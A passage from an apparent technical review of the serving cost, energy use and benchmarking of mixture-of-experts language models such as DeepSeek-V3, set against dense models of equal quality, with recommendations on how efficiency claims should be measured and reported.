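They put both effects into a cost model of 64 GPUs, each with 180 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes per second. It takes the longer of arithmetic time and reading time, then adds the time for any communication that cannot overlap with them. For each context length, a search picks the fastest way to divide the work among the GPUs. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with a hypothetical dense model with q = 5.

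| Context length (tokens) | Batch, DeepSeek-V3 | Batch, dense model | Dense model's speed relative to DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 31,349 | 34,263 | 2.1 |
| 16 thousand | 1,959 | 2,141 | 5.3 |
| 128 thousand | 244 | 267 | 4.5 |
| 1 million | 30 | 33 | 4.2 |
| 4 million | 7 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 16 million | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

At a context length of 1,000 tokens, communication causes the gap. If DeepSeek-V3's arithmetic takes one unit of time, exchanging tokens between GPUs takes 17 units and reading from memory takes 3. The dense model spends 10 units on arithmetic and none waiting for communication. At 128,000 tokens the batches are much smaller, and reading from memory takes 433 units for DeepSeek-V3 and 72 for the dense model. At 16 million tokens, one user's cache fills the memory with either model, so neither can share its weight reads among users and both run at the same speed.

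The dense model was also 4.4 times as fast as Qwen3-235B at 128,000 tokens. Switch-C, an older Google design with 2,048 experts, did not fit on the 64 GPUs.

### Problems with the cost model

All these speeds are calculated, and some are hard to reconcile with other evidence or with each other. The 17 units of communication make up about 85% of DeepSeek-V3's calculated time per token at the shortest context. When Li, Zhang and colleagues timed real MoE layers at NVIDIA, exchanges took between 19% and 45% of the summed stage times. They used a different model and different GPUs, but the gap is large.

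The reading times at 128,000 tokens do not match the size of DeepSeek-V3's cache. At that length the machine reads 9.2 GB of cache for each new token, whichever kind of feed-forward layer the model has. The MoE model's 671 GB of weights, shared among 244 users, add 2.8 GB per token, and the dense model's 105 GB, shared among 267 users, add 0.4 GB. The MoE model would therefore read about 12 GB per token and the dense model 9.6 GB, a ratio of 1.25 instead of 6. Even if the cluster held eight copies of each model's weights and read them all, the ratio would be only 2.5. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena report relative units without byte counts, so the source of the difference is unclear.

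The same calculation gives 1.25 at 16,000 tokens, where the modelled gap is widest. The amounts of cache and weights read per token shrink together as the context gets shorter. When caches fill the memory, the weights make up the same share of the reading as of the occupied memory, and a dense model can save no more than that share.

The published figures are also inconsistent. Applying the cost model's formula to the time breakdown at 128,000 tokens shows the dense model to be 5.9 times as fast, but the throughput table gives a ratio of 4.5.

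Another test is Grok-1, an MoE model from xAI that uses two of eight experts per token. With q = 5, qs is 1.25, so the dense model has more weights than the MoE model and should read more per token. The cost model still estimates that the dense model is 1.6 times as fast. Either something other than weight reading determines the result, or the cost model overstates the MoE penalty. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena consider a lower q more realistic for Grok-1, and at q = 2 the dense model is 2.3 times as fast.

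### How large would the dense model have to be?

The value q = 5 comes from loss figures that Microsoft researchers published in 2022. Rajbhandari, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSpeed-MoE*, trained dense models and added 128 experts to every other feed-forward layer, using one expert per token. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena turned the improvement in loss into a size with a scaling law from 2020:

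q = (loss of dense model / loss of MoE model)^(1/0.076)

Both models in this formula have the same active size. With 1.3 billion active parameters, the losses are 2.34 and 2.12, so q is 3.7. With 350 million, they are 2.60 and 2.29, so q is 5.3. The exponent is about 13, so a 1% error in the ratio of losses changes q by 14%. The law also omits the loss that remains however large the model grows, which newer laws include.

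Rajbhandari and colleagues had measured q more directly by training larger dense models on the same 300 billion tokens. The MoE model with 1.3 billion active parameters performed about as well as a dense model with 6.7 billion, and the MoE model with 350 million performed about as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion. These pairs give q = 5.2 and q = 3.7, so the formula puts the q values for the two sizes in the wrong order. A q of 5 is still reasonable for these models, but unlike DeepSeek-V3, they were small and had a single active expert per layer.

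A larger problem is that the active share leaves out attention and the shared experts. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena multiply DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters by 8/256 and by 5 to get a dense model of 105 billion. But DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion parameters when those parts are included, and five times that is 185 billion. The formula also fails on the model q comes from. Rajbhandari and colleagues' MoE model has 52 billion parameters and uses 1 of 128 experts, so the formula gives a dense equivalent of 2 billion, but the dense model that matched it had 6.7 billion.

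Ling-mini-beta, the Ling team's test model, matched a dense model with about seven times its active parameters. The team's scaling law gives a factor of about 11 at 10²⁴ FLOPs, but that budget is over 3,000 times the largest in the experiments behind it. The factor is also a ratio of training compute, which equals q only if both models are trained on the same number of tokens, so the last row of the table is speculative.

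| Assumption | Equally good dense model | DeepSeek-V3's weights relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| q = 5, active share 8/256 | 105bn | 6.4 times |
| q = 5, 37bn active | 185bn | 3.6 times |
| q = 7, 37bn active | 259bn | 2.6 times |
| q = 11, 37bn active | 407bn | 1.6 times |

In every row, the dense model has fewer weights than DeepSeek-V3, so qs stays below 1. It would exceed 1 only if q were above 18. The correction reduces the penalty but does not reverse it.

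Less sparse MoE models can be cheaper to serve than a dense model of equal quality. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion total parameters on equal compute budgets. MoE models with two and four experts, one of them active, reached a lower loss than the dense model and needed 36% and 61% fewer FLOPs per token, respectively. A dense model of the same quality would have needed either more weights than the whole MoE model or more training.

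Those results also show that q depends on the training budget. Training a dense model of fixed size on more text can improve it, up to a point, so a dense model could match DeepSeek-V3 with fewer parameters if its developer trained it for longer.

### Epoch AI's comparison

Epoch AI holds that an MoE model costs less to serve than a dense model with the same number of total parameters, but more than one with the same number of active parameters.

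For prompts and for slow generation in large batches, an MoE model costs less than a dense model of equal total size because it does less arithmetic. In fast generation, the advantage comes mostly from MoE models tending to have fewer, wider layers, since each layer adds a communication delay. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, has 140 billion parameters in 56 layers, whereas Llama 3 70B has half as many parameters in 80 layers.

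MoE models can also send less data between GPUs than dense models with the same number of parameters. The parameters in each layer of a dense model grow with the square of the vector width, so a dense model needs vectors four times as wide to match an MoE model with 16 experts. If two of those experts are active, the MoE model sends each vector to two places, which is half as much data as the dense model sends. The MoE model sends less whenever the number of active experts is below the square root of the total. DeepSeek-V3 meets this condition, with 8 of its 256 experts active and a threshold of 16. Its attention layers may also be smaller than those of a dense model of the same total size, although Epoch AI expects this to save little.

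An MoE model costs more to serve than a dense model with the same number of active parameters because a fast server still has to read nearly all the experts for each batch. Epoch AI illustrates this with GPT-4, using unofficial estimates of its size. On those estimates, GPT-4 does as much arithmetic as a dense model with 275 billion parameters but reads as much memory as one with 1.8 trillion. Epoch AI averages these figures with layer count and communication, and puts the cost of fast generation at that of a dense model with about 950 billion parameters.

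By this method, DeepSeek-V3 would cost about as much to serve as a dense model of 217 billion parameters for fast generation with short contexts. The dense models of 105 and 185 billion parameters would therefore be cheaper, and those of 259 and 407 billion would cost more. The break-even value of q is 5.9, between the Microsoft and Ling measurements. Epoch AI's formula is a rough guide, so the evidence on q does not settle which model is cheaper.

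When processing prompts, DeepSeek-V3 behaves like a dense model with 37 billion parameters and is cheaper than any model in the table. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena modelled only generation.

### Published serving figures

In March 2025 DeepSeek published a day's statistics from its service, which DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces in English. Groups of 144 GPUs generated the text, and each GPU held only two routed experts per layer, plus the shared expert. To avoid waiting on communication, the GPUs alternated between two batches, computing on one while exchanging data for the other.

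Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that an eight-GPU H800 server generated about 14,800 tokens per second, with each user receiving 20 to 22. That is about 700 users per server and 12,700 in a group of 144 GPUs, so an average expert received about 400 tokens at a time. Arithmetic begins to take longer than reading weights at roughly 300 tokens. DeepSeek's service therefore had enough users, and served each one slowly enough, to benefit from the low active parameter count.

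The company put its costs at $87,072 a day, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Dividing the server price by the speeds gives $0.30 per million output tokens and $0.06 per million input tokens, including cached input. Erdil's estimate of $1.10 for output assumed 116 tokens per second for each user, more than five times the speed of the company's service. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a similar open-source system on 96 H100s, which generated 22,300 tokens per second per eight-GPU server at $0.20 per million output tokens.

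Serving costs rise sharply as replies get faster. In one example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut throughput from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU. A fair comparison between a dense and an MoE model therefore has to hold the speed per user constant.

Memory has a large effect too. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens per second per GPU at 50 tokens per second per user, and SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74.2 at the same speed. Both GPUs have the same peak arithmetic rate, but the H200 has about 1.8 times the memory and 1.4 times the bandwidth. Eight H100s hold 640 GB, less than the model's 671 GB of weights, so each copy of the model has to span several servers. The software also differed, and the H200's throughput was only 2.2 times the H100's when each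 GPU ran at its peak throughput.

Rack-scale machines, which join dozens of GPUs with fast links, have raised throughput considerably. In a 2026 benchmark, CoreWeave served 16,384 simultaneous DeepSeek-R1 requests on 68 GPUs of a GB200 rack, generating 6,496 tokens per second per GPU, or about 27 per second for each request. With larger models, memory capacity matters even within a rack. On the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GB300 racks reached up to 2.83 times the throughput of GB200 racks. SemiAnalysis' *Mixture of experts* attributes this to 50% more memory per GPU, which allowed the work to be spread more widely.

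That last result supports Adhinarayanan and Jayasena's second penalty, because a model with fewer weights would have left more room on the older racks. But none of these figures includes a dense model of similar quality.

### Direct tests against dense models

Rajbhandari and colleagues timed MoE models against dense models of equal quality. On ordinary PyTorch, the MoE model was slower and more expensive than the dense one. On their own serving software, the result reversed, and an MoE model compressed to 27 billion total parameters ran 2.4 times as fast as the 6.7-billion-parameter dense model. The MoE model used 128 GPUs, so that each GPU had few experts to read, while the dense model was fastest on one.

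The comparison favours the MoE model because the dense one still ran on PyTorch. Rajbhandari and colleagues also report a 4.5-fold speedup and a ninefold cost saving over a 175-billion-parameter dense model. They assumed those two models were equal in quality by extrapolating from their small-scale results, and they again ran the dense model on PyTorch.

In DeepSeek's 2024 comparison of two of its own models, DeepSeek-V2, with 236 billion total and 21 billion active parameters, outperformed the company's dense 67-billion-parameter model and generated up to 5.76 times as many tokens per second, according to Volcengine's *DeepSeek 开源周(二)*. By the qs inequality, the MoE model should have been at a disadvantage because it has 3.5 times as many weights. But it also had a new attention design that shrank the KV cache by 93.3%. A dense model could use the same design, so the comparison does not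 isolate the effect of the experts.

*Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) compared the MoE model OLMoE with dense models on two small devices, an Apple M2 and a Jetson. OLMoE has about 7 billion total and 1.3 billion active parameters, and it ran about as fast as its active size would suggest, slower than Llama-3.2-1B and faster than Qwen2.5-1.5B. It generated 114.5 tokens per second on the M2 and 22.9 on the Jetson, while Gemma-2-2B generated 59.9 and 15.4, but OLMoE's file was about 2.5 times as large. The models in these comparisons are matched by size or memory rather than by quality.

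Public results for data-centre GPUs allow a looser comparison. NVIDIA reports that a B200 serves the dense Llama 3.3 70B at 10,000 tokens per second, with 50 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis reports 22,825 tokens per second for OpenAI's MoE model gpt-oss-120B on the same type of GPU, with 155 tokens per second per user. The MoE model has more total weights and still served more than twice as many tokens per second, at three times the speed per user. But the tests used different software at different times, and the models differ in age and training data, so we can infer little about dense and MoE designs from their relative quality.

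### Why developers keep serving MoE models

SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek all spread experts over many GPUs in production. This shows that large companies can serve MoE models at a cost they accept. It is weaker evidence that an equally good dense model would cost more, because developers also pay for training and prompt processing, and those costs may have influenced their choice of MoE.

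In DeepSeek's statistics, generation accounted for about $50,000 of the daily cost and prompts for about $37,000. Suppose the company replaced DeepSeek-V3 with the 105-billion-parameter dense model, and generation became 5.3 times as fast, the most favourable figure in the cost model. Generation would then cost about $10,000 a day. Prompts would need 2.8 times as much arithmetic and would cost about $104,000 if the GPUs ran at the same rate. The total would rise from $87,000 to about $114,000.

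The dense model would break even if it executed its FLOPs about a third faster than the MoE model. This speedup is plausible because DeepSeek's prompt servers ran at only about 15% of peak, counting arithmetic with weights. A dense model with 185 billion parameters would have to execute its FLOPs about 2.4 times as fast as the MoE model. The comparison would be more favourable to the dense model for services with long answers and short prompts.

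The dense model would also cost more to train. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3's final training run, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. A dense model with five times the active parameters would need about five times the FLOPs for the same text, which would add $22 million if it ran the same number of FLOPs per GPU-hour. Even a saving of $41,000 a day on generation would take about a year and a half to repay that, before counting any extra spending on prompts. If the dense model ran more FLOPs per GPU-hour, the saving would repay the extra training cost sooner.

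Adhinarayanan and Jayasena propose training an MoE model and then distilling it, which means training a dense model to imitate its outputs. This might avoid much of the extra training cost, but they did not test it. Rajbhandari and colleagues distilled their MoE models into smaller MoE models, rather than dense ones, to keep the benefits of sparsity when serving them.

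## How should the cost be measured and the claim reported?

Measuring a sparse model's cost requires running it alongside a dense model of equal quality. The result depends on the test conditions as well as the models, so it is of little use to a reader who doesn't know those conditions.

### What a timing test has to fix

Software can change a result as much as hardware can. Pina and De Silva (2026), in *Direct GPU Energy Measurements of Batch-Level Sharing*, ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model that uses 8 of 128 experts in each layer, on two workstation GPUs. With standard library code, which runs the experts one after another, the model took 783 milliseconds to produce one token for each of 16 texts. Their own code, which runs the active experts together, took 157 milliseconds with the same weights, GPUs and activation ratio. Published speeds should therefore be reported with the name and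 version of the software, as well as the type and number of chips.

The number format and the batch size should be reported together, because the effect of one depends on the other. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models. At batch sizes from 8 to 16, the 8-bit version had lower latency in only one of seven comparisons. At batch sizes from 65 to 256, it had lower latency in 11 of 12. The 8-bit version needs extra conversion steps, so it is faster only when there is enough arithmetic for the GPU's 8-bit circuits to save more time than those steps add.

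Prompt and answer lengths matter particularly for MoE models, which are cheap to run when processing prompts and expensive when generating text quickly. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) summarises request logs from real services. In a Microsoft Azure log of coding requests, the median prompt had 1,928 tokens and the median answer had 8. In a log of conversations, the medians were 928 and 41. A test with prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each could make an MoE model look far more expensive than it would be for completing code.

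The test text also matters, because it determines which experts run. Erdil's formula, which assumes independent routing, predicts that a batch of 16 tokens uses 82 of the 128 experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and that a batch of 64 uses 126. On Wikipedia text, Pina and De Silva counted 49 and 77 for the same batch sizes. Some of the overlap in experts between tokens may arise because all their passages came from one collection. Many speed tests use random tokens as prompts because this makes prompt length easy to control, but random tokens may spread over the experts differently from real text.

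The first requests to a server are slow because the software is still compiling parts of the program. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, ran each configuration ten times as a warm-up before ten measured runs. Every entry in a benchmark has to follow the same warm-up rule. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX™*, report that NVIDIA included a warm-up in its entry to their benchmark and AMD did not, because the organisers had not said whether warm-ups were allowed. The parties agreed to ban warm-ups and to make the test up to five times as long, so that the slow start would count for less.

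Repeated runs show whether a difference is larger than the noise. Pina and De Silva locked the GPUs' clock speed and measured the unmodified model before and after each variant, so that drift in the machines would affect both models. With their faster code, results differed by less than 1% between rounds.

The baseline should get as much tuning as the new design. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of NanoFlow, a serving system whose developers reported 1.91 times the throughput of their baseline. In the developers' own breakdown, the new idea contributed only 16%. Most of the gain came from better engineering that the baseline lacked.

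### Why one speed is not enough

Raising a server's speed for each user usually lowers its throughput per GPU, and vice versa. SemiAnalysis compares two systems running GLM-5, an MoE model, on prompts of about 8,000 tokens. An NVIDIA GB300 rack serving 12 requests at once handled about 240 tokens per second per GPU, counting prompt tokens, and gave each user 154 tokens per second. TileRT, a program that serves one request at a time, ran on eight B200s and handled 160 tokens per second per GPU. It gave its single user 340 tokens per second, which is faster for the user but more expensive for the provider.

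A test should vary the number of simultaneous requests and record the best throughput at each speed per user, which gives a curve called the Pareto frontier. The curves of a dense and an MoE model can cross, in which case neither model is cheaper to serve at every speed.

Averages and medians can also hide delays. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two users each wait ten seconds in a queue and then receive a token every 20 milliseconds. One answer has 10 tokens and the other 1,000. Dividing total time by the number of tokens gives 1.02 seconds per token for the first user and 0.03 for the second, although both waited equally long for the reply to begin. In their tests, speculative decoding cut the median time per token by a factor of 1.3 but made the slowest 1% of requests 1.16 times slower. They ask authors to report several percentiles and to test at speeds that users would accept.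 Of the 12 serving systems whose published evaluations they reviewed, four were tested at such speeds.

### MoE-CAP

MoE-CAP, the benchmark whose cost formula appeared in the first section, tests serving systems for MoE models on cost, accuracy and performance. It supports six serving systems and scores the models' answers on tests of knowledge, mathematics and long documents, so it also measures the accuracy a system loses by compressing the model for speed. Its cost measure covers the whole machine because systems that move experts out of GPU memory rely on the CPU, which can draw nearly as much power as a GPU (280 watts against 300 in one pairing Jiang and colleagues mention).

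The usual way to calculate how well a server uses its memory bandwidth assumes that the GPU reads every weight at every step, which is wrong for an MoE model with a small batch. Jiang and colleagues therefore define sparse memory bandwidth utilisation as

S-MBU = (bytes of weights used + bytes of KV cache) / (time per output token × peak bandwidth)

A probe beside each router records which experts the batch uses. The matching measure for arithmetic is sparse model FLOPs utilisation:

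S-MFU = tokens per second × FLOPs per token / peak arithmetic rate

Here the FLOPs per token include attention, the router and only those experts that run.

The bandwidth measure works well. On Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of eight experts per token, the ordinary method overstated memory traffic by more than 260%, while the sparse version came within 1% of the profiled value. The evidence for S-MFU is weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues report agreement within 0.05%, but they mean percentage points, and the figures being compared are below 1%. For one token at a time on Mixtral, they calculate 0.06% where the profiler recorded 0.08%, which is a quarter too low. The probes can also slow the server by more than the 2.2% the paper reports for time per token, since its table includes a rise from 19 to 21 milliseconds.

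Their measurements confirm that the share of weights in use depends on the batch. With eight requests at once, DeepSeek-R1 used 18% of its parameters and the smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite used 53%. Erdil's formula gives 24% for DeepSeek-R1, so the requests again shared more experts than they would have under independent routing.

Jiang and colleagues also estimated that DeepSeek-R1 needs 1,040 GB per second of bandwidth to give one user a token every 0.1 seconds, and 18,901 GB per second to do the same for each user once the batch uses every expert. These figures correspond to reading 37 GB and 671 GB in a tenth of a second on hardware that achieves about 36% of its peak bandwidth. Jiang and colleagues conclude that consumer GPUs such as the RTX 4090 can serve a single user if the system keeps most experts in other memory. But that card holds only 24 GB, so the speed would depend mostly on how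 fast it could load experts from the slower memory.

MoE-CAP's main finding is that current systems do well on two of the three criteria at the expense of the third. Which two depends partly on how cost is measured. On Qwen3-235B, the MoE-Infinity system drew the least power. SGLang, another serving system, drew 2.7 times as much with 8-bit weights but generated over 75 times as many tokens per second, so it used about 1/28 of the energy per token. MoE-CAP covers only inference, so it can't be used to test claims about training.

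### InferenceX

InferenceX, which began in October 2025 as InferenceMAX, is a public benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis that compares chips and serving software. The first version ran every night on hundreds of chips. It served one dense model, Llama 3 70B, and two MoE models, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120B. Chen and colleagues chose three pairs of prompt and answer lengths to represent common uses:

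| Use | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Reasoning | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Summarising | 8,192 | 1,024 |

For each model and chip, the benchmark varies the number of simultaneous requests and how the GPUs share the work, then plots throughput per GPU against speed per user. It also reports cost per million tokens and tokens per megawatt. The organisers asked AMD and NVIDIA to submit configurations close to those in their public documentation, so the results would resemble ordinary use.

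The first version of the SemiAnalysis benchmark used random prompts so that servers could not reuse KV caches from earlier requests. Real services reuse them heavily, and SemiAnalysis has since added a test called AgentX that replays recorded sessions of coding agents. SemiAnalysis reports a median prompt of 140,000 tokens, about 99% of which a perfect cache could supply. Cache reuse is likely to matter for MoE models because it removes much of the prompt processing, where their advantage is clearest.

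SemiAnalysis also publishes accuracy checks beside the speeds and gives total and active parameters where relevant. The benchmark can show which chip serves a given MoE model most cheaply, but not how much a sparse design saves, because it does not pair MoE models with dense ones of equal quality.

### Measuring energy per token

NVIDIA's GPUs keep a running count of the energy they use. A test program reads the counter before and after a run and divides the difference by the number of tokens generated. Vellaisamy and colleagues prefer this to adding up power readings, because on recent GPUs each reading is a one-second average that misses what happens in short runs. The counter covers only the GPU. According to Chung and colleagues, accelerators account for 50–70% of a data centre's power, so a whole service uses considerably more.

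Chung and colleagues measured 46 dense and MoE generative models in 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 GPUs. For language models, they waited until the server was working on a full batch, then divided the energy used from that point by the tokens generated.

Qwen3-30B-A3B activates about a tenth as many parameters as the dense Qwen3-32B, but used only 3.56 times less energy per token. Qwen3-235B-A22B activates 22 billion parameters, fewer than the dense model's 32 billion, but used more energy per token because its weights need more GPUs. Total size also affects energy by limiting how many requests can be batched. gpt-oss-120B could serve only 64 requests at once on one H100 but 2,048 on two, and its lowest energy per token fell by 68%.

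Several studies have measured the MoE model OLMoE against dense models with about the same number of active parameters, roughly one billion. Vellaisamy and colleagues used an H200 GPU, standard library code and ten-token answers. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, used software that runs the experts together. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* used a Jetson.

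| Test | OLMoE's energy per token relative to the dense model |
|---|---|
| H200, 1 request, 512-token prompt | 9.2 times |
| H200, 16 requests, 512-token prompts | 4.6 times |
| H200, 1 request, 2,048-token prompt | 5.4 times |
| H200, 16 requests, 2,048-token prompts | 1.6 times |
| Software that runs experts together | up to 1.5 times |
| Jetson | 2.1 times |

OLMoE's activation ratio is the same in every row. On the H200, its disadvantage shrinks with larger batches and longer prompts, which give each expert more tokens to process. Fernandez and colleagues instead found that larger batches widened the gap, probably because their software had already removed most of the launch overhead that batching would otherwise spread out. The remaining slowdown was in the experts' matrix operation, which took 20% longer than the dense model's for one request and 63% longer for eight.

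In the Jetson study, OLMoE has almost seven times as many parameters as the dense model but used 2.1 times the energy, so the study's own figures do not support its conclusion that energy on small devices follows total parameters.

These comparisons match models by active size, and OLMoE is the better model. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) attempts a comparison at equal quality. It reports that Mixtral-8x7B uses about as much energy per token as a dense 8-billion-parameter model, and two to three times less than dense models of similar accuracy. The study likens Mixtral's quality to that of a dense model with 56 billion parameters. It tested no dense model of that size, and 56 is eight times seven, so it probably assumed the match in quality.

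Energy per token can fall while the energy for a request rises. Vellaisamy and colleagues describe the energy of a batch as

E(N) = fixed energy + N × energy per step

where N is the number of tokens in each answer. The fixed part includes processing the prompt. When they lengthened the answers of a small dense model from 10 to 512 tokens, energy per token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, but the batch as a whole used five times as much energy. Very long answers reverse the trend, because each step has to read a larger KV cache. For a dense 3-billion-parameter model, energy per token rose from 0.34 joules with answers of 128 tokens to 1.6 joules with answers of 8,192. A comparison should therefore give energy per request as well as per token, at the same answer length for both models.

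Even when bytes read are measured directly, energy use does not fall in proportion to them. Pina and De Silva tested a published method that steers the tokens in a batch towards the same experts. With 64 texts in a batch, the model read 31% fewer expert weights but used 18% less energy, because attention and other fixed work did not shrink.

### Why measured figures also mislead

Measured figures go out of date quickly. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* reports that throughput for the MoE model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AMD's MI355X rose from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second per GPU in 26 days, while speed per user also rose. The chip and the model's design did not change, though part of the gain came from moving to 4-bit weights. Comparing the model in its first week with an established dense model would have measured mostly the state of the software.

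Results on one chip may not hold on another. In tests by Vellaisamy and colleagues, every dense model used 16–39% less energy per token on an H200 than on an H100, but OLMoE, with 16 requests and 512-token prompts, used 22% more. OLMoE's energy use relative to a dense model therefore rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Software support also differs between chips. SemiAnalysis found a 20-fold gap between AMD's MI355X and NVIDIA's GB300 rack on Qwen3.5 with the same serving software. On GLM-5.3, AMD hardware running AMD's own software beat the GB300 rack on part of the performance-per-dollar curve.

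Prices are a poor substitute for measured cost. Chen and colleagues point out that a provider must price above cost to stay profitable, and the margin is rarely public. SemiAnalysis notes that providers now charge extra for faster replies, so a price also reflects what users will pay. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites a finding that a model with a lower price per token can cost up to 28 times as much in total as one with a higher price. An MoE model that sells at a fifth of a dense model's price may cost the provider more or less than a fifth as much.

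### What a claim should state

The table lists what a reader needs to check a claim that a sparse model is more efficient. The reasons for each item come from cases in earlier sections.

| What to state | Why |
|---|---|
| The activation ratio and what it is a share of | DeepSeek-V3's ratio is 3.1% of routed experts, 3.5% of all experts or 5.5% of parameters. |
| Its average and its spread over different inputs | AMOR's gates opened for about 40% of tokens on web pages and 98% on code. |
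| Which operations the FLOPs count includes | The same gate openings in Choi's speech network save 1% or 10%, depending on the counting rule. |
| The cost of the router or gate | AMOR's first gate took 525 million FLOPs to save at most 25 million. |
| A dense baseline of equal quality | Ling-mini-beta uses 1/20 of the active parameters of a dense model of its total size, but 1/7 of those of an equally good one. |
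| Total parameters and peak memory | A.X K2 uses 4.8% of its weights per token, but the machine has to hold all 688 GB. |
| Time for the sparse layers and for the whole model | Lin's gates save 45% of the feed-forward work in their own layers and 4% of the model's arithmetic. |
| Training and use, separately | DeepSeek-V3's sparsity saves training compute, but by Erdil's estimate the model costs four times as much per generated token as a dense 70-billion-parameter one. |

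Another experiment by Pina and De Silva illustrates the baseline row. They trained small recurrent networks to control soldiers in a simplified version of StarCraft. One network had 2,048 units in 16 blocks, and a gate chose which six blocks to update at each step. If we count only the multiplication inside the recurrent layer, this network needed 14% of the arithmetic of the ungated network, and it won about as often (89.9% of battles against 89.7%).

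The gated network did not achieve this apparent sevenfold saving at equal quality, because its program computed the full update and then discarded most of it. An ordinary dense network with 416 units won 92.4% of battles and used 1/11 of the gated network's energy. The gate's choices did not help either, since a network that always updated the same six blocks won 90.8%. Pina and De Silva recommend reporting the energy of the whole step with any claim for conditional computation, and showing that the sparse model beats both a fixed selection of units and the smallest dense network that performs equally well.

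### A claim rewritten

The following claim and all its numbers are made up. Suppose a developer writes: "Our model activates 5% of its weights, so it is 20 times cheaper." A sound version could read:

> For each token, our model uses 10 billion of its 200 billion parameters (5%). The router always picks the same number of experts, so this share does not vary with the input. Our baseline is a dense model with 50 billion parameters, trained on the same data to the same loss. The two models' average benchmark scores differ by less than a point. One forward pass, including attention and the router, takes 23 billion FLOPs per token, against 105 billion for the baseline. The baseline took 3.1 times as many GPU-hours to train on the same cluster. We timed both models on eight H200 GPUs with vLLM 0.11.1, 8-bit weights, 2,000-token prompts and 500-token answers, at 50 tokens per second per user. Our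 MoE layers alone process prompts 3.4 times as fast as the baseline's feed-forward layers. The whole model processes prompts 2.6 times as fast as the baseline but generates 20% fewer tokens per second. With 64 users, peak memory is 260 GB, against 110 GB for the baseline. Speeds are averages of five runs after warm-up, and the runs differed by less than 3%.

The factor of 20 came from a comparison with a dense model of 200 billion parameters, but this quality doesn't require a model that large. Compared with the equally good model, arithmetic falls by a factor of 4.6 and training time by a factor of 3.1.

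The saving in use depends on the service. If the dense model spends 40% of its GPU time on prompts and 60% on generation, the MoE model needs

0.40 / 2.6 + 0.60 / 0.8 = 0.90

times as much GPU time, so it is about 10% cheaper to run. For a service that spends nearly all its time on generation, it would be more expensive than the dense model.

### Earlier guidance, and when a proxy is enough

Earlier guidance covers parts of this list. Agrawal and colleagues pose eight questions about tests of serving systems, covering the fairness of the baseline and the choice of models, workloads and metrics. None concerns whether two models are equally good, because these tests usually run the same model on each system. Jiang and colleagues add accuracy and the cost of the whole machine. Wan and colleagues ask authors to state FLOPs per token, active parameters and total parameters together. Dehghani and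 colleagues warned in 2021 that any single cost measure can reverse a ranking.

The guidance differs on how many requests to run at once when measuring energy. Hugging Face's AI Energy Score, a public rating of models, runs one at a time, which is easy to reproduce. Chung and colleagues object that this leaves the GPU mostly idle and makes the figures too high. The choice greatly affects comparisons of sparse and dense models, as the H200 rows for OLMoE show. Developers of software for personal devices need the figure for one request, and cloud providers need the figure for a full batch.

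A FLOPs count is enough on its own if the claim is about arithmetic and the author uses that word. This covers scaling laws such as the Ling team's, as long as nobody reads "seven times less compute" as "seven times faster". A FLOPs count is also a reasonable first screen for a new design whose software nobody has optimised yet, which is why Microsoft AI uses it. Within one model family, on the same hardware and software, a large difference in FLOPs is usually good evidence of a difference in time.

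A FLOPs count cannot support a claim about the cost of serving an MoE model, because the model with fewer FLOPs can cost more to serve, as in Erdil's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3 70B. A FLOPs count is also not enough to support efficiency claims for single-neuron gates, which can make a network slower while reducing its FLOPs.

### Rules that count training operations

Some laws also use FLOPs. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOPs. Such models carry extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting. Equally capable dense and sparse models get different counts under this rule. The main training run of Microsoft AI's MAI-Base-1, an MoE model, took about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the estimate given earlier, which is below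 the threshold, not counting any later training. If an equally good dense model needed five times as many active parameters and was trained on the same text, its run would take about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about three times the threshold. The European Commission can amend the threshold, and can also apply the extra duties to a model below it based on other criteria, including the number of parameters.
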